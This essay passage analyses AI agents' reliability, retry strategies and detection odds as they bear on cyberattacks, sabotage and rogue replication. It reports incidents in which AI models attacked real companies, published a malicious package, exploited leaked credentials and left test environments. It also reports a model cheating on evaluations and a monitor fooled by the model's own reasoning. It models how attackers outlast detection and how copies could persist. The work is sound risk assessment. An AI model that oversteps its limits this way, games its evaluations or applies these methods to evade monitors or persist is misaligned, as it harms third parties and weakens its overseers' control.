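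GPT-5's results on tasks near its own horizon fit the first condition badly. METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of those tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%. Five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But retries don't help with the tasks it always fails, so the share it solves within five attempts is 1/3 + (1/3)(1 − 0.5^5), or about 66%.

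The same pattern helps someone who needs every attempt to work. GPT-5 would succeed five times out of five on about 34% of these tasks, compared with 3% if attempts were independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) shows that this increase occurs whenever the chance of success varies with something the runs share, such as the prompt or the task's difficulty. Agreement between runs therefore weakens both the argument from retries and the twenty-stage argument for high reliability. If all twenty stages were much alike, an agent with GPT-5's pattern might complete the plan about a third of the time instead of once in a million attempts.

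Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement across METR's whole task set. When one AI attempted the same task several times, every run had the same result in 83% of cases. This would have happened in about 60% of cases if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for any given AI.

Runs can show this extra agreement without affecting one another, because every run at a task faces the same difficulty, which human time measures only loosely. But for someone who keeps retrying one task, the effect is the same as if one run did affect the next.

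*The reliability gap*, a preprint by Merlet Echavarría (October 2026), examined how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed four times in a row. According to Zhao, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's first data release and 2.4 times shorter in the second. If runs were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, each run would need an 84% chance of success. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, that would make the four-run horizon about seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. At the measured ratios, an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have a four-run horizon of about five hours, compared with less than two hours under those assumptions.

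Agents are still far from consistent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but completed only 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. If every attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, that second figure would have been 2%. Princeton HAL, a university project that evaluates agents, also reports that agents often fail at tasks they have shown they can do.

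### Tasks an agent has never solved

An agent that fails a task six times out of six may still be able to do it. Six failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%, so an attacker who keeps retrying might get GPT-5 to complete some of the tasks it "always" failed.

Nguyen and Fithian's fullest model allows for this by letting the chance of success vary smoothly between 0 and 1, following a beta distribution. Suppose that the average chance is 50% and that the correlation between two runs of the same task is two-thirds, a figure chosen here to match GPT-5's pattern. Six runs would all succeed on 31% of tasks, all fail on 31% and give mixed results on 37%. METR's rough thirds are consistent with both this case and one in which the tasks GPT-5 always failed are truly impossible for it. The table compares these two cases with independent attempts.

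| Attempts at each task | Solved if attempts are independent | Solved if a third of tasks are impossible | Solved if chances vary smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% | 67% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 67% | 85% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 67% | 91% |

The last two columns are almost equal after five attempts and differ clearly only after many more, so a few runs per task cannot show whether an agent that kept trying would eventually succeed. An attacker could find out by making a thousand attempts, provided that each failure set them back very little.

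### Changing the prompt, the tools or the target

Waiting before trying again probably does little to make the new attempt independent of the last. Zhao compared runs that METR had launched together with runs from different batches and found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agreed more. This suggests that the agreement comes mainly from the task and the model, and less from a temporary server fault. But the test was weak, and would have detected an extra correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same batch only 5 to 13% of the time.

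Rewording the instructions may help more than retrying with the same ones. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* describes an experiment on two benchmarks that ran each task five times with paraphrased instructions. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run, and some of that variation may come from the wording. But Princeton HAL reports that agents choose similar types of action from run to run and mainly vary the order, so a reworded attempt may follow much the same approach.

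Repeated runs can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with nearly the same name, and attacked it in four separate runs.

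Anthropic then replayed one of these runs from various points with small changes to the text. Without changes, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference (67%), because the model already believed the company was real. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. These replays tested the model's willingness to attack, not its skill, but they suggest that a new prompt matters most when it addresses the cause of the repeated behaviour. A prompt also made a difference in Anthropic's AES work, which involved skill. Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find until a researcher told it to keep going.

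An agent that never solves a task can also start to solve it sometimes when its model or resources change. On *CWE-bench*, two models together solved more tasks than either did alone. No model completed AISI's 20-hour network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Attempts can build on each other, as when about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments exchanged notes on a message board (Greenblatt, 2026).

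An attacker gains the most from trying new targets when they don't care which one they compromise. In the GPT-5 example, five attempts at one randomly chosen task produce at least one success 66% of the time, compared with 97% for one attempt at each of five randomly chosen tasks. The second figure is higher because the attacker gets five chances to find a task the agent is good at. This advantage shrinks if the targets share the same defences, such as software that one company keeps secure for all of them.

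### Succeeding before being caught

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that defenders catch and stop the attacker with probability d, and that otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the attacker can try again. Let Q be the chance of succeeding before being caught. The attacker either succeeds at once or, with probability 1 − p − d, is back at the start with the same chance Q:

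Q = p + (1 − p − d)Q

Solving for Q gives

Q = p / (p + d)

The table shows Q for three values of each.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | d = 5% | d = 1% | d = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

At p = 50%, the attacker will probably succeed even if defenders are fairly alert, but at p = 1% the outcome depends almost entirely on d. For a 95% chance of success, d can be no more than one-nineteenth of p, which is about one attempt in 1,900 when p is 1%. The earlier figure of 299 attempts holds only if d is zero.

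Correlated failures lower these chances further. With GPT-5's pattern, and d = 5% for every attempt except those on tasks the agent always solves, the attacker succeeds on all of the tasks the agent always solves, 91% of the mixed ones and none of the impossible ones, for an average of 64%. An attacker cannot know in advance that a task is impossible, and one who persists with such a task will be caught after 20 attempts on average.

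The value of d depends on what an attempt involves. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an effective alarm, d is about 1% for an attempt with 10 actions and nearly 10% for one with 100. For a search on the attacker's own computer, d is effectively zero.

### What failures have cost

An agent can ruin its own chance of success without anyone catching it, and the failure can still lead to harm. In one of the four Anthropic incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its intended target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and further attempts at the exercise useless. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it, and it went on to break into other organisations' systems.

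A failure may also alert defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected it largely with its own AI tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. They had already reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The formula treats success and capture as alternatives, but here the agents partly succeeded before defenders stopped them.

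Stopping an attack also doesn't identify the attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI named its own models as the source five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. An unidentified human attacker could start again elsewhere, and d would then count only the loss of one target.

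A failure can lead defenders to fix one weakness, but others may remain. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents compromised Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and caused an outage in early July. Agents later left their isolated test environment through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same program, which was still open even after an outage that was hard to miss.

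### How Anthropic's incidents came to light

Anthropic began searching old records for incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day it had found three among 141,006 evaluation runs. The earliest of these dated from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so Anthropic found the incidents far too late to stop the runs.

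Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get its fictional target to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's database. Detection did not prevent this harm or rule out another attempt. The model was preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

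These cases give only a rough idea of d. Two organisations noticed nothing, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 78%, and Hugging Face did notice. Anthropic's method is still useful because it started from the agents' own records and could find attacks that the victims had missed. Reports from victims leave out unnoticed attacks, so they make detection look more likely than it is. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

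The chance of being caught also depends on whether anyone is monitoring the agent itself. Anthropic ran the exercises without its usual cyber safeguards and later tested what they would have done. One safeguard, which checks each action in Anthropic's programming product before it goes ahead, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an internal research model that had broken into another company.

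The safeguard alerts the user after three blocks in a row. If blocks were independent, that would take an average of 7 actions when 66% of actions are blocked and about 3,100 when 7% are, whereas the research model's whole run had about 1,330. Blocks probably cluster, so the alert might come sooner. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware would avoid all of these monitors.

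An agent may also stop on its own, as the research model did after it recognised that its target was a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the run, half of such runs would end within about 120 actions and 94% within 500. If the model's decisions were strongly correlated from one stretch to the next, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

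Nobody intended these attacks, so the number of attempts depended on how readily the models attacked. In simulated exercises based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, and the newer models took them only after stating that the setting was fake. Rates in ordinary use could therefore be much lower.

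### One chance or thousands of targets

If every failure ends the project, d equals 1 − p and the formula reduces to Q = p, because there are no retries. This might be true of an agent that tries to disable its developer's monitoring, if the developer would shut it down after one failed attempt. High reliability would matter a great deal to anyone planning such an action, but its absence is not very reassuring, because an agent with a 50% chance of success would still succeed half the time if it tried.

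An attacker who has only one chance at the real target can improve the odds by rehearsing. Suppose an attacker searches a private copy of a program for a way in, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and no chance of detection. After 299 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of having found a way in. If it then works against the real target 80% of the time, the overall chance of success is 76%. Making all the attempts against the real target, with d = 5%, would give a 17% chance. A single success rate and detection rate for a whole project can therefore mislead, because the stages that an attacker can practise in private may tolerate many failures even if the last stage allows none.

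Rehearsal works less well when the attacker cannot copy what matters, such as how a particular company's staff will respond to a suspicious message.

When an attacker has many interchangeable targets, a failed attempt may rule out only one of them, so a low success rate per target can still lead to harm. If the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding at each target before being caught, and the attempts are independent, 17 targets give it a 95% chance of at least one success. The research model in Anthropic's third incident scanned roughly 9,000 targets, tried to enter several, and got into one company using basic techniques, such as reading passwords from an exposed page.

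Defenders can make separate targets behave more like a single target by sharing warnings. One detection led PyPI to remove the malicious package, which protected every system that had not yet installed it. The chance that defenders stop the whole campaign then matters more than the chance that any one victim notices.

### What would measure the chance of being caught

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so they could not be used to estimate d. A better test would have agents attack working networks, with the owners' permission but without the security staff knowing when to expect the attempts. For every attempt, testers would record whether it succeeded, who noticed it, how long defenders took to stop it and whether the same method still worked afterwards. They would also have to repeat attempts after failures, since a first failure might make defenders more alert without stopping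 the attacker.

Such a test would have to be large to show that failing has little consequence for the attacker. Showing with 95% confidence that d, the chance that a failed attempt is detected, is below 5% takes 59 undetected attempts in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 17% chance of eventually succeeding if d is 5%, and a 91% chance if d is 0.1%. The attempts would also have to cover many organisations, because thousands of attempts against one company would mostly measure that company's defences.

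Developers' records could provide some of this information sooner, since they include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Matching the attempts in those transcripts with the targets' security logs would show how many the targets noticed and how many they stopped.

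## Whether benchmark horizons hold for real work

All of these calculations depend on the chance of success per attempt, and most measurements of it come from self-contained software tasks that a program can score. Few harmful projects consist entirely of such tasks. If agents do much worse on other work, an attacker needs more retries, and a long plan fails sooner than one would expect from the published horizons.

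METR found that horizons in other fields were also growing exponentially, but from very different levels. If horizons double every 131 days in every field, the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer work puts visual computer work about two years behind. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single figure cannot describe an agent's abilities across those tasks.

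Memorization may account for part of the published software horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks METR took from HCAST, the source of most of its longer tasks, carry some risk that relevant material was in models' training data. For about a third, the solutions are in training data. This would raise scores on some tasks and not on others, which makes the horizon harder to interpret. Memorization can still help an attacker, because a published method of breaking into an old program works on any machine where the program has not been updated. Memorizing such methods does not help an attacker find a flaw that nobody has described.

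### Office work on a screen

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks that resemble everyday and professional computer work. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, read the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and find missing employee details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking a user simulated by another program.

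The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first version of the test. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first version. The number of tool calls therefore rose with human time, but only about tenfold.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the old test but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Length alone could explain a fall of this size, because on METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, an agent that succeeds on 83.5% of two-minute tasks would succeed on about 15% of tasks 48 times as long. Within the new test, however, the time people needed for a task predicted agents' success less well, because agents often failed at tasks that people find easy.

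If every task is treated as taking 1.6 hours, the 20.6% implies that Opus 4.8 has a 50% horizon of about 20 minutes for this kind of work. The earlier Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, 36 times as long. The 20-minute estimate is crude, but it is close to the lower end of METR's range for visual computer use.

Newer models do much better. OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which would imply a horizon of about five hours if the score counts only finished tasks. If it includes partial credit, it should be compared with Opus 4.8's score of 54.8%, which also includes partial credit, and the improvement is much smaller.

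Partial credit may matter more to an attacker than to an employer. An intruder who gets halfway through a network may already have copied some passwords, whereas half an expense claim is worth nothing. On the longest tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. The agents handled individual steps well but failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors.

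### Work that needs judgment

Automatic tests can also overstate how well an agent does on software tasks, because a program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any colleague. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it scored agents' work as a whole instead of relying on such tests.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks in which success is partly a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did less well than people. The evaluation-design result is striking, but it would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human proposals that the same staff found useful.

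One explanation for the gap is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best in areas such as code and mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of answers quickly. It is poorly suited to teaching a model to choose a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was a good one. If this explanation is right, agents' horizons could keep growing quickly in work that a computer can check, while their judgment improves more slowly.

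In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capability, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer wants. This result doesn't show how far short the models fell, or whether someone with lower standards would have accepted their work.

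### What OpenAI's 46% counts

OpenAI can measure agents on real work without inventing tasks, because its researchers use them all day. Its November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents performed unevenly, succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

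In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI described how it measured success at the time. The tasks were those researchers had given to an agent. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November figure rests on the same method, nobody timed a person doing the same work, whereas METR does this for most of its tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also tilts the sample towards work with a clear result, where agents tend to do best.

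OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take a human, but these estimates are easy to misread as the time agents took. Fortune (2026), for example, reported how many of the successful tasks "that took agents between four and eight hours" had needed human help.

More than half of the successful tasks in that four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. The 46% for shorter tasks excludes successes with interventions, so agents probably completed a higher share if those are counted. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, in which case agents could have completed more than 46% of the shorter tasks alone.

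The overall success rate could change if researchers delegated a different mix of work, even if agents stayed the same. For example, researchers might delegate only the two kinds of work that have separate results, with agents succeeding at 79% of training-run checks and 25% of the other tasks. The overall success rate would then be 36% if training-run checks made up a fifth of the tasks, and 57% if they made up three fifths.

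According to the September post, researchers greatly increased their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs between January and August. This resembles the work agents did well, so the shift would raise the success rate. Researchers also delegated more long and high-level tasks, which would lower it. The doubling from 23% to 46% could therefore overstate or understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate that improvement from the change in tasks by giving old and new models the same sample of past requests.

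### Naam's comparison

The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside AI companies contradict the benchmark trend. He compares horizons at 80% success, taking the internal figures from OpenAI's November post and Google's published documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

For the benchmark horizons, he uses estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, to a METR horizon. For the models that the companies were using, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The corresponding ratios from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114.

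Naam puts the benchmark horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That works out to internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam's 12 minutes and OpenAI's statement in September that its systems could carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days can both be right if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If Naam's 12 minutes and OpenAI's 46% describe the same kind of unaided success, a curve of METR's form through both points has a slope of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. It gives a 24% chance of success on a 16-hour task.

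The choice of 80% therefore makes the gap look larger. If the benchmark curve has a slope of 0.86, OpenAI's ratio of 33 at 80% success falls to about 15 at 50%. A success threshold of 50% or lower is also more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry.

Naam's essay considers the objection that ECI may be the wrong measure. Converting an index into a horizon can introduce error, especially for models beyond the range METR could measure when it warned about horizons above 16 hours. With the same slope of 0.86, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 134 hours. That is more than three working weeks, while Faisal's account of METR's November update gives only one. If the 50% horizon were one working week, or 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 8 hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The objection therefore weakens the ratio of 133 but leaves a gap about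 as large as Naam's main figures.

He also considers whether some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that does not exist, or to use data it cannot reach. METR tries to remove such tasks from its set, but real work still includes them. They can greatly shorten an 80% horizon, because the agent must succeed on more than 80% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. The table assumes a slope of 0.86 for the possible tasks.

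| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the rest for 80% overall | Reduction in the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | none |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 times shorter |
| 15% | 94% | 5 times shorter |
| 19% | 98.8% | 33 times shorter |
| 20% | 100% | no horizon at all |

If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that would explain OpenAI's entire gap at 80% success. But it would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7, so it could not explain a fifteenfold gap there. People could estimate the share of impossible tasks by attempting a sample of those that agents failed.

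Another possible cause is that OpenAI and METR base their hours on different kinds of people. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, the same work will count as far fewer hours than METR's newcomers would need. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. A difference that large would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7, even if the agent's abilities were the same.

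Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Results on longer tasks suggest otherwise. With a slope of 0.86, a rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% at a fixed task length means that the 50% horizon grew 3.4-fold. Over the seven months from March to October, it therefore doubled about every four months, close to METR's trend. A fixed share of impossible tasks could explain both results, since it would limit success on short tasks but leave plenty of room for improvement on long ones. Another possible explanation is that agents are getting better at hard tasks but still make careless mistakes on easy ones.

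The objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies is harder to assess because, without comparable figures, outsiders cannot tell whether its internal horizons are as short as the other two companies'. Naam says that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticises it for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its study of the company.

### Which figure suits harmful work

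Breaking into a computer system is much like METR's tasks, because an agent can often tell at once whether a step has worked. An employer may reject a program that nobody else could maintain, but an intruder may only need a program to run once. The drop that METR saw when it scored work as a whole is therefore probably larger than the drop an attacker would see.

Agents have also shown this skill outside simulations, in the incidents involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Some of the targets were easy to enter, so the incidents are better evidence of what agents can do against weakly protected systems than against well-protected ones.

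METR's headline horizon combines security tasks with software engineering and machine learning tasks, so it cannot show whether agents are better or worse at security than at the other tasks. Measuring a security horizon would require applying the same procedure to security tasks alone, with many lengths from a few minutes to several days.

AISI's 20-hour network gives one point on such a curve. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, which suggests a 50% horizon of about 32 hours if the slope is 0.86. With so few attempts, anything from 6 to 200 hours is plausible, and one network cannot represent all of security. Still, even 6 hours is much longer than 18 minutes, which is what Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would become if it shrank as much for security as horizons do for visual computer work. On this evidence, the benchmark figure is a better guide to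 attacks on undefended networks than Naam's 12 minutes.

An intrusion is close to a benchmark task while it goes unnoticed, but it becomes messy once defenders respond. They change passwords, disconnect machines and plant false information, so what the agent learned an hour ago may no longer be true. Agents handled this kind of change badly in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where they missed new information and acted on an outdated picture of the task.

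Harmful tasks that work through people also vary in how messy they are. Sending a fraudulent message is a short task with a clear result, because the victim pays or does not, and an agent can try another wording on the next person. Persuading a particular official over several months is messier, because the official may be polite without being convinced, and the agent might not learn for weeks which remark did the damage. Running an organisation adds disputes, changing goals and staff who conceal their mistakes. METR's tasks include no continuing exchange with a person, so its horizon should not be used to predict success at long-term persuasion or running an organisation. The judgment tasks are closer, but scoring a philosophical argument is still very different from managing people.

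The figures from inside OpenAI fit some of this work better because they come from real requests, ambiguities included. But the 46% includes only tasks that agents finished without intervention, and a human attacker can intervene just as a researcher can. A criminal group could have an agent search for a way into a company, then have a member phone the employee whose approval the agent needs. An agent acting against its developer's wishes would have to make that call itself or find someone willing to.

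## Which quantity sets the limit for each route to catastrophe

Evaluators cannot measure a horizon for every kind of harmful work, so they must judge a new model by the measures they have. METR and the AI companies use different measures, partly because they look for different kinds of harm.

### METR's twenty hours

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, for two developments that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or sets off a rapid acceleration in some other way. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run without humans and keep those resources when people try to shut the systems down.

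METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. It then estimated how long a horizon OpenAI's models could reach by April 2026. It resampled its data to produce many plausible pairs of horizon and growth rate, and started each projection 60 days early in case OpenAI already had an equally capable unreleased model. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. Most other projection methods gave less than 20 hours, and METR judged even 20 hours too short for either precursor.

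METR considered a task length of 20 hours safe, but the report gives no figure for where the danger begins. If leading models can now finish tasks that take a person a working week, as Faisal writes, they have passed 20 hours. METR could not use the same argument to show that these models are safe, though passing 20 hours does not in itself make them dangerous.

METR's reasons mostly concern reliability. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to do nearly all the engineering with little oversight, because in at least some areas, checking and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand. An agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would have to perform far more complex operations, far more dependably. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tasks. Earlier agents that could solve hour-long programming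 problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

For sabotage, METR looked at the 80% horizon. It considered whether the model might have secretly spoiled its own evaluation, and thought an 80% horizon above two hours was unlikely. It took this as a sign that the model was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage. The assessment did not cover misuse by people, so METR did not have to consider an attacker who can tolerate a thousand failures.

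The horizon was much less useful in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

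METR (2025) announced periodic assessments of each company as a whole, rather than of single models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that these assessments examine whether a developer's training might be hiding worse misbehaviour, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating the developer's research. A time horizon would help with the third question but would be of little use for the first two.

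### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability levels for each kind of risk. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High level, and while still developing one that reaches the Critical level.

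A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The definition is based on demonstrated results and does not include how long the work would take a person, how long the model takes or how often it fails.

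OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

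OpenAI does not report how often Astra failed in the expert-led tests. This matters little for this threshold, because an attacker can look for flaws in private and needs only one attack that works. It is harder to meet the definition's requirement of "many" with one browser and one operating system. Irregular found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, though it may have used a stricter standard for what counts as hardened.

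OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement depends partly on elapsed time. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months. The second criterion measures the whole company's progress, so a very fast agent would not meet it if people then spent months checking its results. At the High level, the model is worth as much to each researcher as a very good mid-career engineering assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below the High level.

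Task length appears only in the research categories of OpenAI's framework, which cover risks that OpenAI does not yet consider ready for thresholds. One category is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI does not specify a length in hours. Another is the ability to survive, copy itself and cover its own costs, which is close to what METR calls rogue replication.

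These thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, though two weeks later the company still judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

Anthropic also measures the pace of research. According to the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, its threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report supported its conclusion about automated research with internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR (2026) found this case inadequate because the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and because Anthropic overlooked the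 possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

### Attacks repeated across many targets

For an attacker with many targets, the longest indivisible task is usually a single break-in. AISI's 20-hour network suggests that current models can complete even a fairly long break-in when nobody is defending. If one fails, the attacker usually loses only that target. Agents with a modest horizon can therefore do a lot of damage in total, but it is less clear that they could cause a catastrophe this way.

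If each break-in does $1 million of damage, an attacker would need 200,000 of them to reach $200 billion. At the 17% chance of success per target used earlier, that means trying about 1.2 million targets, which would give defenders many chances to notice and warn each other. The campaign is far more plausible if one flaw gives access to many systems at once, because the attacker can then find that flaw in private.

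Once such an attack starts, speed matters most. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, after 15 systems had run it. The agent's success rate on each system hardly matters if an attacker can reach a million systems before the software's makers release a fix. If a fix is available within an hour, speed in that hour determines how bad the attack is. OpenAI's cyber thresholds suit this route because they are based on whether a model can produce the attack at all, but they do not measure how fast defenders can respond.

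### An agent that keeps itself running and funded

A self-sustaining agent has to earn or steal money, rent or take over computers, and move before anyone shuts it down. None of these jobs needs to take a person months, and the agent can try again if an attempt to earn money fails, but it has to keep doing them indefinitely. A single agent with a 99% chance of surviving each month would have only an even chance of lasting 69 months.

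Copies change this. Suppose that each copy has a 60% chance of surviving a month, and that every survivor earns enough to run two copies the next month. One copy then becomes 1.2 copies on average. Let q be the chance that the descendants of one copy eventually die out. They die out if the copy fails in its first month, or if it survives and both of the next month's copies die out:

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

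The relevant solution is q = 2/3, so a single copy has a one-in-three chance of founding a group that lasts. With ten independent copies, the chance that at least one founds a lasting group is 98%, even though 40% of copies fail every month. If monthly survival fell to 50%, each copy would leave an average of one copy the next month, and every group would eventually die out.

This gives some reason to doubt that rogue replication needs agents as reliable as METR expects, because the agents only need to gain copies faster than they lose them. But the calculation assumes that copies fail independently, and copies of one model share habits that an investigator can learn to recognise. If there were also a 5% chance each month that a cloud company or the police shut down all the copies together, the group would have at most a 54% chance of lasting a year. A group that is easy to recognise would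 therefore need to be much more careful, and METR would be right to emphasise reliability.

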